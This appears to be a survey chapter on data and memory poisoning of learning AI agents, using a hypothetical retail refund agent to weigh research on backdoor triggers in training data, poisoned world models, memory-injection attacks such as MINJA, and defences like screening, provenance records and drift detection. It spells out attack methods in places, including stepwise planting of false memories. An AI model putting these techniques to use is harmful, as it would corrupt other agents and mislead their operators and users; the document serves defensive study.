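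Rando and Tramèr also trained for two rounds with 3% poison. The trigger then worked, but less well than after one round with 5%, even though the training had included more poisoned prompts in total. They took this to mean that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than their number. The evidence is thin, because the second round repeated the same prompts instead of adding new ones. Their dataset also stayed the same size, so the number of distinct poisoned examples rose with the share.

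The 5% threshold can be much lower for an attacker with access to more than one stage of training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that were first taught to refuse harmful requests, then trained on human preferences. When 0.5% of the refusal examples were poisoned, about 23, clean preference training reduced the trigger's success to almost nothing. When only the preferences were poisoned, 2% of them had to be poisoned before the trigger always worked on a small Qwen model. With the 23 poisoned refusal examples in place, 1% was enough for nearly complete success. When the second stage used a reward model, neither attack did much alone, even with 5% of the preferences poisoned, but the two together succeeded. A retailer that tested ratings and staff corrections separately could miss such a combination. The attackers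 fixed their material in advance, so the results don't measure what an attacker could gain by adjusting the second batch after seeing the effect of the first.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase when trained with 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only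 0.00016% of their training text.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model, which is closer to what the retailer does every week. In these tests, the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

Souly and colleagues also found that packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. If so, someone attacking a system that learns continuously might do better to spread ratings over several weeks. But further training on clean data slowly weakened the trigger, so an attacker who stopped might lose some of the effect. The study covered only hidden triggers, and it didn't test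 whether those planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did test whether poisoning survives later training, using a more difficult behaviour, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted documents in the initial training text that associated a trigger with a command to download and run an attacker's program, then used clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, their largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts. The share fell to 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, it was 1.4% in a single training run.

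That is ten times as many documents as Souly's team needed, for a far weaker effect. But the documents were shorter, so the total amount of poisoned text was similar, at roughly 500,000 tokens (word fragments) compared with 420,000. The number of documents required therefore seems to depend on what the attacker wants the model to do and how much clean training follows. The experiment doesn't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training text is the better measure, because every run used the same amount of training text.

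For general damage, the share may matter more. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ k · εᵃ,

where k and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If a is 2, a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. If a is one half, it still does about a third. Halder and colleagues prove that a should normally be 2 when a small amount of poison changes the training objective smoothly, but their models followed other powers, which they explain by rare examples having an unusually large influence. Their runs of equal length don't separate number from share either. The theory is nevertheless about shares: the model minimises a weighted average of its errors on clean and poisoned data, and ε is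 the weight on the poison.

These findings are consistent if the poison's effect depends on how much honest data covers the same cases. Honest text never contains the secret trigger, so adding more of it does little to counter the attack. General damage, by contrast, affects cases for which the model has plenty of honest examples. For the refund agent, the relevant measure would be the perfume group's share of ratings within a type of claim. If the retailer doubled its other business, the group's overall share would fall from 3% to about 1.5%, but it would still supply half of the ratings on missing perfume.

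Adding honest ratings on perfume may not fix the problem. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports tests of poisoned examples meant to give a model a persona. When the number of poisoned examples was held at 600, adding clean examples of the same kind could make the effect stronger. When the clean data consisted of general instructions instead, the model almost never showed the persona. This is the reverse of what the explanation above predicts, at least for that type of attack. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that mixing in clean data could weaken a different attack, but only if the defender had enough data it could trust. A retailer that can't tell honest perfume ratings from false ones doesn't have such data.

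### Poisoning an agent's expectations

Some agents have a world model, a component that learns from experience to predict what is likely to happen after each possible action. The agent uses these predictions to compare plans before acting. A refund agent might predict whether a customer who is refunded first will still return the goods. Someone with access to the warehouse scanner could record returns that never happened. The agent would then wrongly expect some customers to return goods they intend to keep, even though every star rating was honest.

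In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested this sort of attack on simulated robots. The robots' world models had already learned from a million clean records, each giving a situation, an action and what happened next. The researchers then trained the models on 5,000 new records, and the attacker could alter 10% of them. In those, the attacker could change only the record's account of what happened next, not the situation, the action or the reward. In the main tests, the attacker also had a full copy of the world model and knew how its owner would train it.

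The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker searches for a false world model that leads the robot to make bad plans but stays close to the truth. In the second, the attacker picks the records that disagree most with the false model and changes their outcomes to reduce

(1 − α)(1 − cos(g, g*)) + αD.

Here g is the change that training on the altered data would make to the robot's model, and g* is the change that would turn it into the false model. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. D measures how much the size of the alterations differs from that of the model's ordinary prediction errors, so a small D makes the altered records look like normal mistakes. The weight α sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection, and was 0.9 in most of the main tests.

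The attack lowered the average score on all twelve main tasks, by 4% to 25%. The table shows the results for six of these tasks and, for comparison, the effect of altering the same share of records at random.

| Simulated task | Loss from random alterations | Loss from the designed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Dog-like robot running | 5% | 25% |
| Hand twirling a pen | 15% | 22% |
| Robot arm playing football | 1% | 14% |
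| Cheetah-like robot running | 1% | 4% |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 17% | 8% |
| Robot arm stacking cubes | 19% | 17% |

The carefully designed attack clearly did more harm than random alterations for the running dog and the football player. For pushing and stacking, random alterations did at least as much harm, so an attacker would have gained nothing from the extra knowledge and computation. Results for the pen varied so much between repeated runs that the difference between the two attacks may be due to chance. These settings favoured concealment, and the attack generally did more damage when the researchers relaxed that requirement.

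They tried several defences. One compared each new record with the predictions of a clean world model and raised an alarm when the errors built up. On the pushing task, it caught 40% of the poisoned sequences when the attacker made little effort to hide, with false alarms on 6% of clean ones. Against the main attack, it caught 8% and did hardly better than guessing. During training, a second defence discarded the 20% of records with the largest errors. They tested it on the walking task, where the attack did more damage with the defence than without it, perhaps because the defence discarded clean records and kept the poisoned ones.

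The owner could also monitor how well the world model predicts events during use. On the pushing task, the typical error roughly doubled after the attack, which might be noticeable, but by then the robot is already acting on bad plans. All the defences were fairly simple, and Hu, Sun and Zheng acknowledge that stronger detectors might succeed. Most of the tests used a single type of world model, and the results for an attacker without a copy of it were only preliminary. Adding clean training data while keeping the number of altered records fixed weakened the attack but didn't eliminate it.

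## Poisoned memory

A false memory affects an agent without any training, whereas poisoned ratings and records have no effect until someone trains a model on them. If an agent saves text after one conversation and relies on it in another, its policy has changed even though its weights are the same.

### How an agent learns from its notes

Suppose a customer tells the refund agent that Northway, a courier, marks parcels as delivered before its vans arrive. When the conversation ends, the agent chooses to save this remark as a short note. Three weeks later, another customer claims that a Northway parcel never came. The agent searches for notes that resemble the claim, retrieves this one and, because of it, refunds the customer despite a record of delivery.

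*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, expresses the cycle in two formulas:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here xₜ is the request in session t, Mₜ₋₁ is the memory left by earlier sessions, and ρ is the search that finds the relevant notes, cₜ. After the session, the procedure U updates the memory using τₜ, the record of what the agent observed and did, including web pages and tool results. In *MemoryDojo*, the attacker alters a tool's result in one session only, because the memory carries the false text into later ones.

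Untrusted text can influence each step. The agent decides what to keep by reading text that an attacker may have written to look important. Many systems then extract facts and reword them instead of saving the original, which offers some protection. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack that survives this rewording by disguising its trigger as a name, which language models tend to copy unchanged. At retrieval, the search finds notes that resemble the customer's wording, so someone who has planted a note can later bring it up by writing a similar claim. When the agent acts, a forged receipt or tracking page can seem to confirm the note.

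A benchmark also called *MemPoison* (2026) compared ten agents. Those that kept passages of text intact were the most vulnerable. Summarising weakened the attacks somewhat, and agents that split text into separate facts resisted better. Text from tools and other agents corrupted memory more often than text from users, so a courier's web page may be a greater risk to the retailer than its customers' messages. Some attacks spread a falsehood over several records, each plausible alone, and worked only if the agent retrieved them together.

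Making an agent's memory less active would reduce the risk, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that agents do better on long tasks when they save and retrieve memories freely. The paper also reports that doing so gives attackers more openings.

### Why a stored falsehood is different

A hidden instruction on a receipt can affect the agent after the claim is finished only if the agent saves it. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) isolates the effect of saving an instruction by using four separate sessions. In the first, a user asks the agent to find and save compliance rules from a company's document store, where an attacker has planted one or two documents. The next two sessions are harmless, and the fourth gives the agent an opportunity to carry out the planted instruction. The agent can't see the earlier conversations, so if it carries out the instruction,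 the instruction must have come from its memory rather than its conversation history.

Someone who investigated only the fourth session would find a harmless request and a note in the agent's own memory. The note may have been there for a long time. *Hidden in Memory* studies documents and web pages that cause an assistant to save a false memory about its user. This memory can lie dormant and then reappear in several later conversations.

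An attacker can poison an agent's memory with forged records of past successes instead of instructions. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes this attack, in which the agent imitates the forged records without any trigger. Memory can also fill with misleading successes when ratings are honest, but a forger can choose which mistake the agent learns.

### What an ordinary user can plant

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an attacker can poison an agent's memory just by asking it questions. Their attack, MINJA, requires a memory that all users share, but the attacker can't interfere with other users' questions or edit the memory directly. Many other attacks on memory assume that direct editing is possible.

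Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's agent to confuse patient A with patient B. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds that A's data has moved to B's record. The agent accepts this, looks up B, and saves the question together with its reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question with a slightly shorter addition, and the agent retrieves the earlier record, copies its reasoning and saves the result. After four or five cuts, the addition is gone, and the memory holds an ordinary question about A followed by the agent's own statement that A's data is under B. When a doctor asks about A, the agent retrieves this record as an example and looks up the wrong patient. Shortening the addition makes this retrieval more likely, because the agent searches for similar questions and a doctor's question looks more like the final version than the first.

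Dong and colleagues tested one agent that shopped online, one that queried hospital databases and one that answered multiple-choice questions. In each setting they tried nine pairs of a victim and a target, such as two patients or two products. For each pair, the attacker asked 10 or 15 questions, mixed with 30 or 50 from regular users. Injection success is the share of the attacker's questions for which the agent produced the intended false reasoning. Attack success is the share of later questions about the victim that led to the same false reasoning.

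| Task | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records (MIMIC-III) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medication records (eICU) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

On average, injection succeeded 98.2% of the time and the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time. The shopping and hospital agents performed about as well as before on unrelated questions, so an operator tracking their general accuracy would have noticed little.

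The way these agents saved records helped the attacker. The hospital and multiple-choice agents kept every record because their users couldn't judge the answers. The shopping agent kept only the purchases its user found satisfactory, but during the attack that user was the attacker. A refund agent that saved every decision that received a five-star rating would have the same weakness.

The attack also depends on shared memory, which is realistic for a company's agent that learns from all its customers but less so for a personal assistant that keeps separate notes on each user. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could hijack a user's account, which is possible but requires more than asking questions.

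### Whether the attack works in a fuller memory

An agent that has been in use for a while will have legitimate records that compete with the false ones. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested MINJA on a health-record agent with two smaller models. When the memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With six legitimate records in memory, two of them about the victim, the success rates fell to 6.67% and zero, respectively.

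The attack's success rate recovered when the agent retrieved more records for each question. Retrieving ten records instead of three raised it from 6% to 38% with GPT-4o-mini and from zero to 27% with Llama. The Llama agent had accepted nearly all the poisoned records even when it never acted on them. An operator who saw no wrong answers could therefore make the agent unsafe by increasing the number of records it retrieves.

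Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very difficult in real health systems, which hold millions of records. Their experiment is too small to establish that, because it used one pair of patients and one test question, and in the main comparison the attacker had only two attempts to plant the falsehood. Doubling the attempts made no significant difference, but the researchers think this was because their agent compared questions letter by letter. In most of Dong's tests, the agent compared meanings instead.

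Dong and colleagues had also varied the number of honest questions. Raising it from 25 to 100 cut attack success on patient records from 68.9% to 31.1%. Success fell only from 95.6% to 88.9% on medication and from 98.9% to 97.8% on shopping. They suggest that questions about patients are short and follow the same pattern, so honest records about other patients crowd out the false ones. If so, the size of the memory matters less than the number of honest records that resemble the victim's question more closely than the planted ones do. The refund agent might be fairly safe on claims about broken kettles, which it handles every day, but vulnerable on claims about a courier that the retailer began using last week.

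A later attack, GhostWriter, shows a similar gap between planting a false memory and having it take effect. Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory* reports that researchers at New Mexico State University got false memories into current agents about 98% of the time and that about 60% of these later took effect. Good tools can widen the gap. For their Stanford student project, *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, Arora and Menon trained an attacker that became good at planting memories the agent would retrieve. The agent often read the false memory but still answered correctly because it could look up the true value with a tool.

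### Attacks that develop over many sessions

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague now at the University of Regina studied 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The colleague described the work in an article for The Conversation, which Stuff republished. The attacks were of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The article doesn't define these terms. In the refund agent, chain poisoning would presumably plant notes that do harm only in sequence, and policy rewriting would replace one of the agent's working rules. Backdoor triggering would plant a hidden trigger through memory instead of training, and slow drift would change the agent's behaviour in small steps.

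The researchers found that evaluating one step at a time could miss slow drift and backdoors. Suppose the agent pays claims of up to £20 without checking delivery, and an attacker plants ten notes that each raise this limit by £4. A test that compares each version with the previous one and raises an alarm at a change of £10 would not detect the limit's rise to £60. A test against the original limit would raise the alarm at the third note. Neither test would reveal a backdoor unless it happened to include the trigger.

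Some attacks also looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they took full effect. An operator who saw odd behaviour subside might wrongly conclude that the attack had failed. The article therefore supports testing over many sessions, but it gives no success or detection rates, so it does not show how many attacks such testing would catch. *Remembering More, Risking More* also supports testing over many sessions. In its tests of eight memory designs for office assistants, an agent's safety on the same data changed substantially as its memory filled up.

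### Attempts outside the laboratory

The best evidence of real attempts comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Many of the links were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to provide a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts were designed to insert whole passages of marketing copy. Promoters of free software for making such buttons described it as a way to get a website cited more often.

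Every case involved a real business, and one sold security products. Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many memories had changed. It said that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The study therefore shows that companies are trying this, but not that it works.

Criminal use seems to be rarer. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, said that attackers weren't yet using the method broadly and that most demonstrations came from researchers. This is one specialist's judgement, and dormant memories are hard to detect, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence of safety. But his judgement is compatible with Microsoft's findings, since a company that wants more recommendations takes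 a much smaller legal risk than a thief who wants payments.

### Screening what goes into memory

An operator can have a second model read each proposed memory, or the request behind it, and reject anything suspicious. Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o as the judge. In one version of the instructions, they described the trick used against the hospital agent, and in a more general version they told GPT-4o to flag any potential risk.

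| Task | Attacks flagged, specific instructions | Attacks flagged, general instructions | Harmless requests flagged, general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| Medication records | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| Online shopping | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The specific instructions worked only where the defender already knew the attack. The general instructions also rejected legitimate notes, and how many depended heavily on the task. Suppose the refund agent proposes 1,000 notes a week and 10 of them are poisoned. At the rates for patient records, the screen would catch about nine of the poisoned notes but also reject 673 of the 990 legitimate ones. At the rates for medication records, it would still catch about nine but reject only 59 legitimate notes. The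 retailer couldn't know in advance which case its notes would resemble.

Sunil and colleagues tried a more elaborate screen, which gave each proposed memory a trust score between 0 and 1. With GPT-4o-mini, the screen rejected all 23 candidates that reached it, so it let in no false memories but no useful ones either. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. Every accepted entry scored exactly 1, so raising the threshold would not have filtered out the poisoned ones. The score even used the correct answers from the test data, which an operator wouldn't normally have.

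*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* found that screens built against ordinary prompt injection only partly cover memory attacks. The GhostWriter team proposed combining screening with stricter rules about what an agent may save. Digital Trends reports that this significantly reduced the attack's success and kept the agent useful, but gives no figures.

### Sources, confirmation and expiry

Kasabji recommends recording where each memory came from and when. If the retailer learns that a courier's web page was false, it can use these records to delete every note that came from the page. But a simple record can mislead, because the requests behind Microsoft's buttons reach the assistant as if the user had typed them. In MINJA, the harmful statement is part of the agent's own reasoning, so the record would have to show that the reasoning relied on a stranger's claim.

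Forcepoint, a security company, proposes using such records to decide which memories need a closer look. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, its design raises a memory's risk score if the text is meant to control future behaviour or introduces an unfamiliar supplier. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the system holds it until the user confirms it. TechRadar reports no measured results for the proposal. The design suits a personal assistant better than a refund agent, because a dishonest customer would confirm a false note and the retailer would have to ask its staff instead. Checking for contradictions also misses a falsehood that is the first information the agent receives about a subject, and it flags accurate updates whenever the returns policy changes.

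Expiry limits how long a false memory can do harm. Sunil and colleagues' design lowers each entry's trust score as it ages and stops retrieving the entry once the score falls below a threshold. If trust fell by 10% a week and the threshold were 0.5, an entry that started with a perfect score of 1 would remain usable for six weeks, whether it was true or false. The retailer would lose what it had learned about last Christmas well before the next one. Dong and colleagues also point out that an attacker can plant the record just before the victim asks.

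Another approach is to let memory carry facts but never rules, and to reload the real instructions from their original source. *AI Agent Memory Poisoning*, by the consultancy Convective, advises this for the summaries that agents write of their own work when a long task no longer fits in their input. This would stop a note that told the refund agent to approve all perfume claims, but not the note about Northway, which is phrased as a fact and has the same effect as a rule to ignore Northway's delivery records. It also wouldn't stop MINJA's claim that one patient's data has moved, which is phrased as a fact too.

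### Checking memories when the agent uses them

Some defences check memories only when the agent retrieves them. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes one, SMSR, that runs the agent several times with different memories removed and excludes any memory whose absence significantly changes the chosen action. This can catch a harmful note that looks innocent, but it can also exclude true and useful notes, because they change the action too. The repeated runs also take time. A-MemGuard instead looks for a memory that leads to different reasoning from the others. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that this can't work for memories that store plain facts, because they contain no reasoning to compare.

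Checking the proposed action may be more reliable than judging the memory behind it. Kasabji suggests that a person approve irreversible actions such as payments, though the retailer built its agent to avoid the need for human approval. Sunil and colleagues suggest comparing claims such as a changed patient number with a database that the attacker can't alter. The refund agent could likewise check the ledger before each payment, regardless of its notes about Northway. This would protect the retailer where the ledger contains independent evidence of delivery, but the ledger can't show whether a kettle was broken when the customer opened the box.

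## Telling real change from manipulation

Learning from customers exposes the refund agent to a problem that goes beyond any particular attack:

1. A useful learner must change its decisions when the world changes.
2. An attacker can produce data that looks the same as data from a real change.
3. So no rule that uses only that data can follow the real change and ignore the attack.

If both premises hold, the conclusion follows however the learner works. But each premise has exceptions, and the words "only that data" limit the conclusion to learners that use no other information.

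### Sixty broken kettles

Suppose the retailer usually gets 10 honest claims a week about a £40 kettle, but this week it gets 60. Each of the 50 extra claims reports a cracked base and includes a photograph. The factory may have shipped a faulty batch, or a fraud ring may have bought 50 undamaged kettles and faked the photographs. The messages, pictures, order dates and star ratings are the same in both cases.

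A rule that uses only this material must treat both cases alike. If the retailer pays the extra claims, the ring can take £2,000, and if it refuses them, 50 honest customers may be left with broken kettles. A more capable model wouldn't help, because the material is the same in both cases. The retailer can estimate from past experience which case is more likely, but reading the claims doesn't change that estimate. If the odds of a faulty batch were 3 to 1 beforehand, they are still 3 to 1 afterwards.

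Real forgeries are usually imperfect. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any pattern in the data. Then for any rule,

P(pay | faulty batch) − P(pay | fraud) ≤ d.

If d is 0.1, a rule that pays for 95% of faulty batches also pays for at least 85% of frauds.

Now suppose the retailer picks three of the 60 claims at random, asks for the kettles back and inspects them. If the batch is faulty, all three will be broken. If a ring is at work, only 10 of the 60 kettles are broken, and the chance of picking three of those is

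(10/60) × (9/59) × (8/58) ≈ 0.35%.

Three broken kettles therefore multiply the odds of a faulty batch by about 285, which the 60 messages could not do. The retailer could also open some unsold kettles from the same batch, since the ring has never touched those.

### Where the premises give way

A learning agent doesn't have to learn about every change from feedback. The retailer sets its own returns policy, so it can tell the agent when the policy changes, and the agent can ignore any "change" that customers report. The agent can also wait before acting on a surge of claims, but that makes honest customers wait too, and it only helps if better evidence arrives in the meantime.

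Imitating a real change can also be expensive. Real buyers of a faulty batch would live in the areas where the retailer delivered it, and their kettles would have neighbouring serial numbers. To match this pattern, the ring would need many accounts and kettles from the same batch. An attacker with limited resources may be unable to get them, and the proofs in the next section rely on attackers having such limits.

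Outside evidence can distinguish real change from manipulation only if the attacker can't control it. A fraud ring could crack its kettles before returning them, though it would then get back only what it had paid. That would deter a thief, but perhaps not someone willing to lose a few kettles to teach the agent to pay later claims. An accomplice in the warehouse could also defeat the inspection. And inspection can't check a customer's claim that a bottle of perfume never arrived, because there is nothing to send back.

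### What Hu and Duan prove

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask when a learner can still reach the right answer while someone is poisoning its data. Their learner receives T batches of data, which they call tasks. After batch t it chooses the weights w that minimise

Lₜ(w) + ½‖w − wₜ₋₁‖²,

where Lₜ is the average error on the new batch and the second term penalises moving away from the previous weights. A matrix Hₜ sets how strong the penalty is in each direction. This is regularisation-based learning, which engineers also use to limit catastrophic forgetting. The learner converges if its error, compared with that of the best possible weights, shrinks to zero as T grows.

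Hu and Duan classify attacks by frequency, size and shift. A frequent attack poisons a number of batches that grows in proportion to T, while an infrequent one poisons at most a fixed number. An attack is unbounded if its budget per batch, the average squared size of the alterations, grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if it grows more slowly. A shifted attack pushes the data in some direction on average, while the alterations in a non-shifted attack average to zero.

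| Frequency | Size | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Convergence with a check on consecutive updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Convergence, faster with a specially chosen Hₜ |

The impossibility theorem covers the top two rows. It shows that for some problem instances, no regularisation-based method can guarantee convergence, even if clean data follows the same distribution in every batch. Learning may still succeed on other problems or with other kinds of learner.

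The proof uses a learner that estimates a single number. For the refund agent, this could be the percentage of missing-perfume claims that are justified. Suppose the true figure is 60% and a ring's feedback adds Δ = 20 points every week. If yₜ is the figure that honest feedback would have suggested in week t, the update becomes

wₜ = cₜwₜ₋₁ + (1 − cₜ)(yₜ + Δ),

where cₜ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the penalty on change is stronger. If the estimate starts with an error of m₀, its average error after T weeks is

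Δ + (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T)(m₀ − Δ).

If the product of the c's shrinks to zero, the error approaches the full 20 points. Otherwise, some of the initial error remains forever, even without an attack.

Learning cautiously delays the damage from manipulation without preventing it, and it also slows the response to real change. With every cₜ at 0.9 and a correct starting estimate, the agent is wrong by 13 points after ten weeks. If the true figure had risen to 80%, the agent's estimate would have risen by only 13 of the 20 points in the same time.

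The two worlds from the kettle example appear again here, because a true figure of 60% with the ring produces the same feedback as a true figure of 80% without it. Any learner that sees only this feedback gives the same estimate in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 10 points in one of them. In this example, the difficulty therefore also affects methods that the theorem doesn't cover.

The attacker in the proof poisons every batch. Hu and Duan's definition of "frequent" also includes an attacker who poisons one batch in ten indefinitely, but the proof doesn't show what that weaker attacker could achieve. Convergence is also a strict standard, since a permanent error of half a point fails it, as does one of 20 points. Star ratings stop at five, so unbounded attacks have little relevance to the retailer, who should worry about the bounded, shifted attack.

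### Rare attacks and constant noise

Rare attacks are easier to handle because the learner can compare poisoned batches with clean ones. The size of an update is a poor warning by itself. A large update may mean that the new batch is poisoned, or that an honest batch is correcting a model that earlier poison had damaged. Hu and Duan therefore compare two consecutive updates in a way that cancels the influence of older weights. For the one-number learner with a constant c, their score is proportional to the size of

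(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) − c(wₜ₋₁ − wₜ₋₂) = (1 − c)(ỹₜ − ỹₜ₋₁),

where ỹ is the feedback the learner actually received, poisoned or not. What remains is the difference between this week's feedback and last week's. If the score is unusually high, the system discards both batches and restores the weights from before them.

Hu and Duan prove that, for linear models where an attacker can alter only the labels, the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned batches. Twice as many poisoned batches would therefore take about four times as long to overcome. The proof also assumes that the right answer never changes, so it doesn't cover cases where the check might flag real change as an attack. A sudden batch of faulty kettles would produce the same jump in the score as a sudden fraud. A fraud ring that added the same 20 points every week would cause a jump only when it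 started.

In tests on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each divided into 100 batches of 500 images, the check detected all ten poisoned batches. On CIFAR-100, final accuracy was close to that of an unattacked model. Ordinary monitoring would have missed the poisoning, because accuracy during training gave little warning of it. But the attack on CIFAR-100 was crude. It added 10 to each of the 768 numbers that described each image and was not designed to keep the score low.

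If an attacker frequently adds bounded noise, discarding suspicious batches would leave almost nothing to learn from. Hu and Duan instead choose Hₜ to make the model less sensitive where the noise would do the most harm. With a fixed noise budget, the bounds for their method and the older one they compare it with both shrink in proportion to 1/T, so the gain is a constant factor. They prove this gain only for a special case in which the most vulnerable directions stay the same.

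In a CIFAR-100 test where the attacker could alter every batch, their defence lost less accuracy than two established methods, iCaRL and elastic weight consolidation (EWC). iCaRL stores old examples and mixes them into later training. It had done better than EWC when attacks were rare, because its clean examples limited how far the attacks could shift the model, but it did significantly worse under constant noise. An operator who doesn't know how often attacks occur therefore can't tell from these tests whether storing examples will help.

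### One poisoned batch

An attacker may not need repeated access. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls the data for one task but can't see the model or any other task. The attacker leaves the labels correct and uses ordinary image distortions such as blur.

In one test, a model learned the ten categories of CIFAR-10 two at a time. The attacker blurred every image of one category in the third pair. This "bait" encouraged the model to tell the two categories apart by blur instead of by what the images showed. The table gives final accuracy without and with the attack. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) is a method for preserving the model's earlier responses while it learns new categories.

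| Training method | Earlier categories | Later categories | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories together | 93.4% → 93.8% | 92.4% → 92.7% | 93.1% → 83.8% |
| LwF | 62.3% → 43.8% | 63.9% → 50.2% | 60.5% → 46.0% |
| EWC | 11.6% → 3.7% | 24.0% → 24.9% | 18.2% → 14.8% |

When the model learned all the categories together, the attack damaged only the poisoned pair, but with LwF the damage spread to categories the attacker had never touched. EWC lost no accuracy on later categories, but its accuracy was so low even without an attack that this is weak evidence of resistance to poisoning.

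In tests of LwF on CIFAR-100, a tenfold increase in the penalty that makes the model resist change reduced the loss on later tasks from 12.6 to 7.4 percentage points, but raised the loss on earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1.

The attacker must distort nearly all the images in the chosen categories. Distorting 80% of them did much less harm than distorting them all. If the same is true of ratings, the perfume ring would not supply enough of them, since it supplies only half the ratings on its product. Someone who supplied the whole first batch of data on a new product might still meet the requirement.

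Checking accuracy on held-back data may not reveal the attack, because an operator normally takes that data from the same new batch, so it is poisoned too. Pawlak and colleagues found that accuracy on such data looked reasonable while accuracy on clean images was much lower.

Pawlak and colleagues also proposed saving the model before each task and restoring the saved version if the model's internal responses changed too much. They set the threshold using a clean task near the start. Their simplest threshold caught 80% of attacks that distorted every category in a task and 60% of bait attacks. In the bait tests, it also wrongly flagged about 2% of clean tasks. At those rates, if one task in 50 contained bait, nearly two in three alarms would be false, because clean tasks would far outnumber baited ones. Storing 2,000 clean examples from earlier tasks prevented the damage from spreading, but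 they consider it unrealistic to assume that stored examples are always clean.

### Changing things slowly

A patient attacker can avoid sudden jumps. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like and treat deviations as possible attacks. An attacker who adds useless traffic during training can make a later attack look normal. In the experiments, adding 10% more traffic to the affected links raised the share of attacks the detector missed from 4% to 24%.

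Their "boiling frog" attacks increased the extra traffic over several weeks while the detector kept retraining. Growth of 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacks a 50% chance of evading detection. An alarm that compares each week only with the one before can miss such growth, just as it would miss the planted notes that raised the agent's refund limit £4 at a time.

Slow poisoning doesn't always work. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reports tests on a type of detector used for industrial control systems. The attack gradually shifted the training signal from normal readings towards those the attacker wanted to hide. Larger attacks could not be completed without setting off an alarm, either on the poisoned data or on a clean sample the operator had kept for checking.

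That clean sample is a form of trusted reference data, a small set of checked examples or outcomes that the parties being judged cannot alter. It stays fixed while an attacker changes the learner's behavior, but it goes out of date. If the retailer shortens its return period, checking against last year's correctly decided claims will raise alarms about an agent that is following the new policy. A later section explains how to learn with trusted reference data.

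### Drift detectors under attack

Many operators use a drift detector, which raises an alarm when new data differs from old data. The detector does not distinguish real change from manipulation. It would also miss a group of colluding raters who had supplied false ratings since the agent's first day, because their ratings would cause no drift.

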